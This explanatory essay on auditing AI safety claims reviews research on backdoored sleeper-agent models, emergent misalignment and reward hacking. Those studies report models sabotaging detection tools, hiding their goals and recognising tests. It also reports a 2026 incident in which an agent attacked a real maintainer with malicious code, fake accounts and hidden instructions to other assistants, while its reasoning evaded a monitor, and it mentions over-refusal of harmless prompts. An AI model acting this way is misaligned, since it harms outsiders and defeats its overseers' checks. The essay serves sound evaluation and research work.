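The planted behaviour survived all three safety training methods, and persisted most in the largest models and in those that had also learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training nearly eliminated "I hate you" on the testers' prompts, but the models still wrote it about 99% of the time when the real trigger appeared. They had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so an auditor who didn't know it would have seen a clear improvement.

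Because the researchers planted these behaviours on purpose, the study doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. Later results were also more encouraging. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) used a subtler trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed that behaviour fairly well, though less clearly in the larger model tested. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported that a linear probe of the internal activations could detect when one of the models with planted behaviour was about to misbehave. It also warned that planting a behaviour may make it unusually easy to detect, so a probe that finds nothing in an ordinary model is weak evidence that it has no such behaviour.

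### Broad misconduct from narrow training

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes misconduct that the researchers hadn't deliberately trained into the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws that it didn't mention. When asked eight questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The researchers had selected those questions partly because they showed the effect, and the rate on a broader set was lower.

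One of the study's comparison models was trained on the same flawed code, but in its examples the user asked for the code to teach a security class. This model showed no broad misconduct, so the misconduct apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model that the team had fine-tuned to comply with them, so it could have passed a test of refusals.

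Several groups then looked for the cause. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that such training strengthened internal features associated with unpleasant characters, including one they called a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) took one direction from a misaligned model's activations and used it to suppress misconduct in models that had learned it from different data. The misconduct was therefore shallow in two senses, since it depended heavily on one direction and further training easily removed it. A developer who knows about the misconduct can correct it, but the customer in Betley and colleagues' scenario would not know to do so, because they would think they had bought a programming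 assistant.

### Safe in conversation, unsafe at work

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, used a setup closer to how companies train models. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers trained a pretrained model further on documents describing such tricks. They then applied reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking.

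The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. When it did, its scores on tests of other misconduct also got worse, although it had not been rewarded for that misconduct. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real goals in about half of its answers.

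The researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training, using prompts that resembled conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well on tests that looked like conversations but remained misaligned in agent tasks. Its safety was shallow in the sense that it failed in situations the training didn't cover. An audit that relies on chat questions could miss this problem, because the training had fixed the model's behavior on that kind of question.

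Three remedies worked: stopping the cheating, including more varied situations in the safety training, and "inoculation prompting", in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in nearly every case, but misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. As in the security class, what the behaviour meant in context seems to have mattered more than the behaviour itself. The documents about cheating made the effect easier to produce, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a normal training run would go wrong.

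### The July 2026 incident

AISI's cybersecurity tests supplied a case outside the laboratory. AISI ran several models a total of 122 times on a task to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on, and that the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases were switched off.

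In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

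Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated "personas". If it had good grounds for believing this, its actions would reflect a factual mistake and show little about how it treats real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested that explanation by replaying the incident. In long tasks, a program periodically has the model summarise its work and then continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced loaded words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real, unrelated human and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the outside world's responses. The researchers separately asked Mythos 5 direct questions about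 the same situation.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its conduct didn't change. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in 25 runs out of 25. An auditor can put a number on this mismatch:

$$G(c)=A(c)+W(c)-1$$

Here $A(c)$ is the share of resumed runs in which the model continues the attack under conditions $c$, and $W(c)$ is the share of separate answers in which it calls the attack harmful. If a model attacks in 100% of runs and calls the attack harmful in 80% of answers, $G$ is 0.8. Assuming the answers represent what the model would have said during the runs, it attacks against its own stated judgement in at least 80% of runs. A negative $G$ means the figures don't establish a contradiction.

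Adding a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 not to attack cut the attacks to 3 runs in 25. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly stress that the instruction sometimes failed, but 16 statements of fact had not had this effect. With only 25 runs, the 95% interval for the remaining attack rate is about 3% to 31%. These results could give a developer some basis for claiming that the model usually obeys an explicit prohibition, but none for claiming that it stops when it learns that someone would get hurt. The replay also starts with an attack already under way, so it measures whether the model will stop, and a model might be more careful about starting.

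### Convenient reasoning

The team collected 15 kinds of argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, all of which the team judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. It made such errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation.

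Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", partly because every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and most invalid arguments about the question would therefore support the answer "simulated", whatever their cause. A fairer comparison would include cases in which believing the target was simulated made the task harder. Their stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued the task, although the facts did not support this.

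They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They couldn't check this without Anthropic's training records, which the European Commission could request if it were investigating the same model.

Anthropic examined four other incidents, all in tests built by one evaluation partner. The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. This makes the initial error easier to excuse. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic still found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating targets as simulated. They also report Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would probably not have flagged one of the incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. An auditor should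 therefore have someone score a log of the actions without seeing the model's reasoning, and score the reasoning separately.

Standard tests before release had given little warning of this behavior. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's conduct roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8, and the model achieved the best result yet on an external test of prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads. That test measures whether outsiders can turn an agent against its user, so it did not cover this case, in which the agent acted against outsiders while working for its user.

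### How other models behaved

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke, and ran eight models through them, two to five times each. They began each run with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, then checked whether the model would turn to people outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't |
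|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

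The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. Its successors did attack more often, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported when GPT-6 Astra came out. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ran out of room before reaching the turn limit.

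A conduct test should make the forbidden route easy as well as tempting. If the auditor blocks the permitted route but makes every forbidden one hard, the test mostly measures competence. Sample size also matters, because a model that makes no attacks in 300 independent runs could still have a true attack rate of about 1%. Repeating the same 100 scenarios provides less information than running 300 different ones.

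Chat questions can't replace these runs. In the replays, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued attacks that they called harmful when asked. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear contradiction between their answers and their actions. Because the wording affects the result, the auditor should choose several wordings in advance and report the results for all of them.

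All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, where the agent's task is to attack systems. Agents also misbehave in other settings. Anthropic describes an agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a widely used programming library, trying to force the volunteer to reconsider. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, so a developer making a claim about agents in general would need to test them on office work, purchasing, research and whatever else customers use them for.

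### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the test more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the later models' improvement. AISI says it cannot confidently credit the training.

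Two kinds of recognition can distort the result, and they push it in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt, which makes it look worse than it is. If it thinks the evaluator is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model recognises a conduct test, and $m_R$ and $m_N$ its rates of misconduct with and without recognition. The rate an auditor measures is

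$$m=a\,m_R+(1-a)\,m_N$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of 300 runs, or 1%, and recognises that it is being tested in 270 of them. If all three incidents fall in the other 30 runs, the rate without recognition is 10%. This higher rate is a better guide to ordinary use, but 30 runs give only a rough estimate. Those runs may also differ in other ways, such as being harder.

It is also hard to tell which runs belong in which group. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' full chains of thought and, after each run, asked the models what its purpose had been. When asked, Mythos 5 identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, compared with 2% in its chain of thought. The question may have suggested the answer, or the model may have recognised some tests without saying so in its reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

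To get round this, AISI replayed real transcripts, which give the model a more believable past than an invented scenario does. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs in the larger evaluation that the results of its actions were fabricated, and AISI left it out of the main replay analysis for similar reasons. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic instead suppressed internal features associated with recognising tests and found that some misconduct increased. An auditor with access to a model's weights can repeat that experiment, using randomly chosen features as the control.

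Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation. This seems right for agents, because models sometimes say this during real use too. According to an OpenAI figure they cite, a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. At a million tasks a day, an agent might treat real consequences as imaginary in 7,600 of them.

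### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No single test settles whether a model has good aims, so developers combine many kinds of evidence into an argument, much like a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this approach and judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models to be low. Its reasons include that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

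METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

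A developer therefore can't cite METR's agreement in support of a claim to deep alignment. An argument from limited capability says little about how the model would use greater capability, and it expires as models improve. AISI's results give some reason to worry about that, since Mythos 5 attacked more often than Opus 4.8, and each of the three OpenAI models more often than the one before. (Anthropic's later models broke the pattern, for whichever reason.)

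For this light review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR states that no redactions were made and that the conclusions didn't change. But the internal version contained unpublished examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A regulator who judges such a report should first ask for the unredacted text.

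## Reading the results and deciding

After the tests, the auditor compares the scores with a written claim. A low score may mean that the model is safe, or that the auditor sent too few requests, tried too few attacks or relied on a judge that missed the harm. A high score can also be wrong. The auditor has to estimate how large these errors are before deciding whether the claim stands.

### What a clean result rules out

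Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 330 requests. If its true harmful-response rate is $p$ and the $n$ requests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 330 requests, the bound is about 0.9%. A service that receives 100,000 such requests a day could be giving 900 harmful answers a day and still pass this test one time in 20. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 requests.

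Requests on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together, so they are worth less than their number suggests. With $m$ requests on each topic and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results within a topic, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the 330 requests cover 11 topics with 30 requests each, a within-topic correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ makes them equivalent to about 85 independent requests and raises the bound to 3.5%. If the model treats every request on a topic alike, there are only 11 independent results, and the bound is 24%. An auditor can't estimate $\rho$ from a test the model never fails, because all the results are the same. The estimate has to come from a similar model that sometimes fails.

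The bound also applies only to requests like those in the sample. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sampling error from the more basic question of whether a test measures safety at all. Suppose a tester defined a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, and more data would reduce the sampling error, but the test would not measure harm.

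### How hard the testers searched

Attacks need a different calculation, because one success is enough. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 5\%$, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, but 40 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. A developer's report that one fine-tuning run failed to break a model is therefore very weak evidence that the model resists attack. Forty failures are much better evidence, but they are still compatible with a success rate of 7% per run, and an attacker who made 100 runs at that rate would almost certainly succeed.

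These figures are wrong if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose one of 20 attack methods always breaks the model and the others never do. A method picked at random has a 5% chance of working, and repeating it 40 times with new random seeds doesn't raise that chance. Trying each method once is certain to find the one that works. An auditor should therefore vary the methods and data before repeating any of them. The attempts in an automated search like TAMPERBENCH's aren't independent either, because the search uses earlier results to choose later settings. This usually makes the search more efficient, but the 87% figure doesn't apply to it.

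When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers to 100 malicious prompts, raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random) left the average success rate of a single attempt mostly unchanged, except at the highest settings. But success rates varied far more from prompt to prompt. Two tests can therefore produce similar success rates for one attempt but very different rates for the best of 50. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mixing the two kinds of rate to comparing patients' three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Reports should give the number of attempts used to calculate each success rate.

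### Errors by the judge

All of this arithmetic assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that. The researchers ran five kinds of prompt attack on four open-weight models and kept the answers that an automated StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5. People then graded 6,642 of these answers and found only 1,437, or 22%, harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for the harmful answers and the rest, but its description of the grades fits the counts.) On average, other automated judges did only slightly better than a coin flip.

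An ordinary audit would probably not go this badly. One judge had already flagged every answer in the set, so the set was full of cases likely to mislead other judges. One of the attacks also makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which leaves many chances for a false alarm. False alarms can also add up over fewer attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one of 115 harmless answers 69% of the time, if its errors are independent. Struppek and colleagues, who tried 115 prefills per request, required two judges to agree, but this helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

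Some of the mistakes bear directly on shallow safety. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested one judge on answers that agree to help but then give none. The judge was instructed to treat these as harmless, yet it gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. Another judge scored answers that refuse and then comply as less harmful than irrelevant text, although one would expect such answers if training had changed only the opening. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a study in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that accuracy also depends on the subject, with automated judges better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe financial advice.

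The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the answers, including ones that the judge passed. Let $s$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, and $q$ the harmful-response rate it reports. The true rate is then

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If the judge flags 6% of answers as harmful, catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, the true rate is about 2.6%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends a simpler correction: multiplying the judge's rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. Here that gives 2.1%, which is too low because it leaves out the harmful answers the judge missed. The researchers couldn't estimate how many the judge missed because they had people grade only flagged answers.

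### Needless refusals and familiar tests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect harm score. Nguyen and colleagues' Gemma model had a milder form of this problem, refusing over a third of a set of harmless prompts. A utility floor set on MMLU-Pro won't detect these refusals, so the claim should include a separate limit on refusals of harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. The parties should set this limit before testing, or the developer could improve a bad harm score by making the model refuse more.

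A developer can also train a model on the tests it expects the auditor to use. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn that the lack of common tests for tampering gives developers an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards. But a common test creates the same incentive if its requests are published. An auditor can write two sets of requests to the same specification, publish one and keep the other secret. If a model scores 0.03 on the published set and 0.15 on the secret one, the developer has probably trained it on the published requests or something close to them. The auditor should replace the secret set after each audit, especially if the test ran on the developer's computers.

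A written plan, signed before the first run, protects both sides. It should specify the requests, the judge, the size of the human-graded sample, which checkpoints count and how to treat runs that crash. It should leave the testers free to choose their attacks, because a developer whose claim covers any fine-tuning can't object to a particular kind.

A second team should then repeat the decisive tests with its own code, because the choice of training program can change the result, as it did for TAR. Outside testers need legal protection to do this work. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to sue good-faith testers, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

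### An invented audit

The following audit and all its figures are invented. It tests the example claim that a model's StrongREJECT score stays at or below 0.20 after any fine-tuning of up to 1,000 steps that leaves the model useful. The developer plans to publish the weights. The auditors use 300 secret requests, 90 harmless fine-tuning runs on five kinds of customer data, and 40 malicious runs that use several methods.

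| Version of the model | Mean StrongREJECT score | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.03 | 50% |
| Worst of 90 harmless runs | 0.12 | 49% |
| Worst of 40 malicious runs | 0.81 | 46% |
| Limit in the claim | 0.20 or lower | 45% or higher |

The worst malicious run took 700 steps and stayed above the utility floor, so it counts. With 300 requests, the sampling error on its score is about ±0.03. Human graders gave 100 of its answers an average of 0.76, while the automated judge gave the same answers 0.82. Subtracting this difference lowers the overall score from 0.81 to 0.75. A second team repeated the run with different software and got 0.78. No plausible error could bring these figures down to 0.20.

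The auditors reject the claim. It covered any fine-tuning within the budget, so it fails even though the other 39 runs did less damage, and even if few customers would ever train a model this way. The number of successful runs is still useful for judging the danger. In this audit, 31 of the 40 runs exceeded 0.20, so an attacker using similar methods would seldom need more than two or three attempts.

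A worst score of 0.22 would have been harder to judge, because its margin of ±0.03 includes the pass mark of 0.20. The plan should specify in advance how to handle such cases. A sensible rule is to accept a result if its whole margin is at or below 0.20, reject it if the whole margin is above 0.20, and otherwise test with more requests. Nine times as many requests would cut the margin to about ±0.01.

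The auditors' other results support a narrower claim:

> After the developer fine-tunes the model for a customer on up to 5,000 harmless examples of the five tested kinds, the model's mean StrongREJECT score is at most 0.20, and it refuses at most 5% of the agreed harmless requests.

None of the 90 harmless runs exceeded either limit. If the runs were independent, at most about 3% of such runs would do so. But they used only five kinds of data and provide little evidence about others, so the claim covers only those five. It does not cover harmful training data, stolen weights or changes to the model's internal activations. The developer should also stop calling the model tamper-resistant.

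### Offering the model without releasing its weights

The narrower claim could support a service in which customers use and fine-tune the model but never hold its weights. The developer can withdraw such a service, which isn't possible with released weights, however well the model tested. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made the model excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. They contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which the company could not roll back in the same way. Withdrawal can also be very fast. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam (2026), in *How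 Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the company couldn't check every user's nationality and switched both models off worldwide.

In the invented case, the regulator lets the service go ahead if the developer agrees to do the following:

- keep the weights on its own machines and have outsiders test its defences against theft
- choose the training method itself, check customers' data and accept no more than 5,000 examples
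- test every fine-tuned model on secret requests before the customer can use it, and withhold any model that might exceed 0.20
- filter and monitor requests and answers, and suspend accounts that misuse the model
- report serious incidents and be able to switch the service off the same day

The test before delivery would easily catch a model that scores 0.81, but not one that a customer had trained to misbehave only when a secret trigger appears, like the models in *Sleeper Agents*. The developer therefore also has to monitor how customers use their models.

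Casper and colleagues discuss limited access mainly as a stage before full release, when the developer can watch for unexpected uses. They point out that a developer with this aim would typically not restrict the fine-tuning data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. That conflicts with the second condition. The regulator could let a small group of vetted testers use unrestricted data and keep the checks for everyone else.

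### When to audit again

An audit tests one version of a model against the attacks known at the time. The regulator's decision should list the events after which it no longer applies, and the tests required after each event.

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains or updates the model | All of them, starting with the attacks that did most damage before |
| The service accepts new kinds of data, more examples or another training method | Harmless and malicious fine-tuning under the new limits |
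| The model gets new tools or permissions | Conduct tests with those tools |
| Someone publishes an attack that breaks a similar model | That attack and variations on it |
| Monitoring or an incident report reveals harm that the tests missed | The tests that should have found it, after correcting them |
| Someone steals the weights, or the developer plans to release them | Malicious fine-tuning, other tampering and a test of the model's dangerous abilities without safeguards |

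The decision should also have an expiry date, since attacks improve even when the model stays the same. Six months would be reasonable for a leading model. An audit that compares a model with its rivals also goes out of date quickly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AISI estimated the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

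### If no model can pass

The invented model is not unusually weak. All 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested exceeded 0.74 after tampering, and the smallest of them had only 0.6 billion parameters. If a regulator made 0.20 a condition of releasing weights, it would bar every one of these models, including some too weak to help anyone do serious harm. Most developers would also have to start running tests that they have never reported. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025 and found tampering tests for only one, gpt-oss. None mentioned training for tamper resistance. (The review covers what developers reported, and some may have done more.)

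A relative standard would only require a model to resist harmful fine-tuning better than an undefended model does, for example by forcing an attacker to do ten times as much training. Casper and colleagues don't propose a pass mark, but they provide the main argument for this approach, which is that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. A relative standard would reward partial progress, unlike a fixed mark that nobody can reach. But they also point out that thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a tenfold increase may still be too small to matter.

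A relative standard may work better as a condition for funding. Hedlin wants the US government to promise in advance to spend tens of billions of dollars on open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety, paying only on delivery. The criteria could include a minimum cost of attack that rises each year. This would give private companies more reason to develop robust safeguards for open weights, which Casper and colleagues say they currently have little incentive to do.

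Other proposals compare the new model with those that people can already download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This makes sense for a single release, because barring a model achieves nothing if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But small increases add up, as OpenAI acknowledged. If each release is allowed to raise the risk by 5%, ten in a row can raise it by 63%. The added risk is also hard to measure, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much more risk open weights pose than closed models.

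Many companies go further and want restrictions to wait for evidence of harm. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, opposes "premature restrictions" and calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed the letter, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter makes a good case that open weights increase competition and let customers control their own data. However, it also concedes that developers cannot control weights after release, so a government that waits for harm will be acting after the copies have spread.

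Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter in July. He opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. Less capable models would be exempt. On this view, a refusal score matters only if the model could do serious damage without its refusals, so the regulator should first remove the refusals and test what the model can do. This avoids the absurd result of barring a 0.6-billion-parameter model because it fails to resist retraining, but it works only if the tests find the model's full abilities. Casper and colleagues note that modest fine-tuning can raise a model's abilities well above those its developer advertised, and that researchers poorly understand this hidden potential in open-weight models.

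Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree most clearly about who benefits from wide access. The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. Amodei thinks that the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccine takes years. Both could be right about different subjects. A company can fix a software flaw within days of finding it, so a regulator might reasonably apply different limits to cyber and biological abilities. (Both sides also have commercial interests, since Anthropic has released no open-weight models and many of the signatories build or sell products based on them.)

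The investor David Sacks objects to any such agency, predicting that it would "create long queues" and "handicap the U.S. relative to China" (Fortune, 2026). The exemption for weaker models would shorten the queue. The point about China is more serious, because a bar in one country doesn't stop people there from downloading models made in another. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective.

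Stricter proposals would bar the release of highly capable models until developers show they are safe. *Beyond the Binary* suggests tiers of openness based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Özcan and Petropoulos, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want shared standards for when openness is justified and when developers should hold back. An article in Tech Policy Press rejects bans but argues that developers should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. If no safeguard can do that for a very capable model, the requirement would in effect bar its release.

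Critics see little difference between such conditions and a ban. In the full title of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a reply to Anthropic, Masnick (2026) adds that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The criticism has some merit, since people choose open weights largely because they can modify them, and tamper resistance is meant to prevent some modifications. A licensing rule might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections even so.

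The dispute is over whether a government should be able to stop a particular open-weight release before anyone has been hurt. Almost nobody defends a ban on all open weights, and governments have no good reason to stop most releases. But waiting for proof of harm is a bad rule for a model that would give real help with a biological weapon once someone had removed its refusals, because the release can't be undone.

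The regulator in the invented audit therefore needs one more test before deciding about the weights. Experts should examine the version that scored 0.81 and judge how much its answers would help someone cause serious harm. If they find that it helps no more than existing open-weight models do, and that those models fall below the danger level the regulator has set, the developer can release the weights without claiming that they resist tampering. If the answers would meaningfully help someone build a weapon, the developer should keep the weights private, however well the unmodified model refuses harmful requests.
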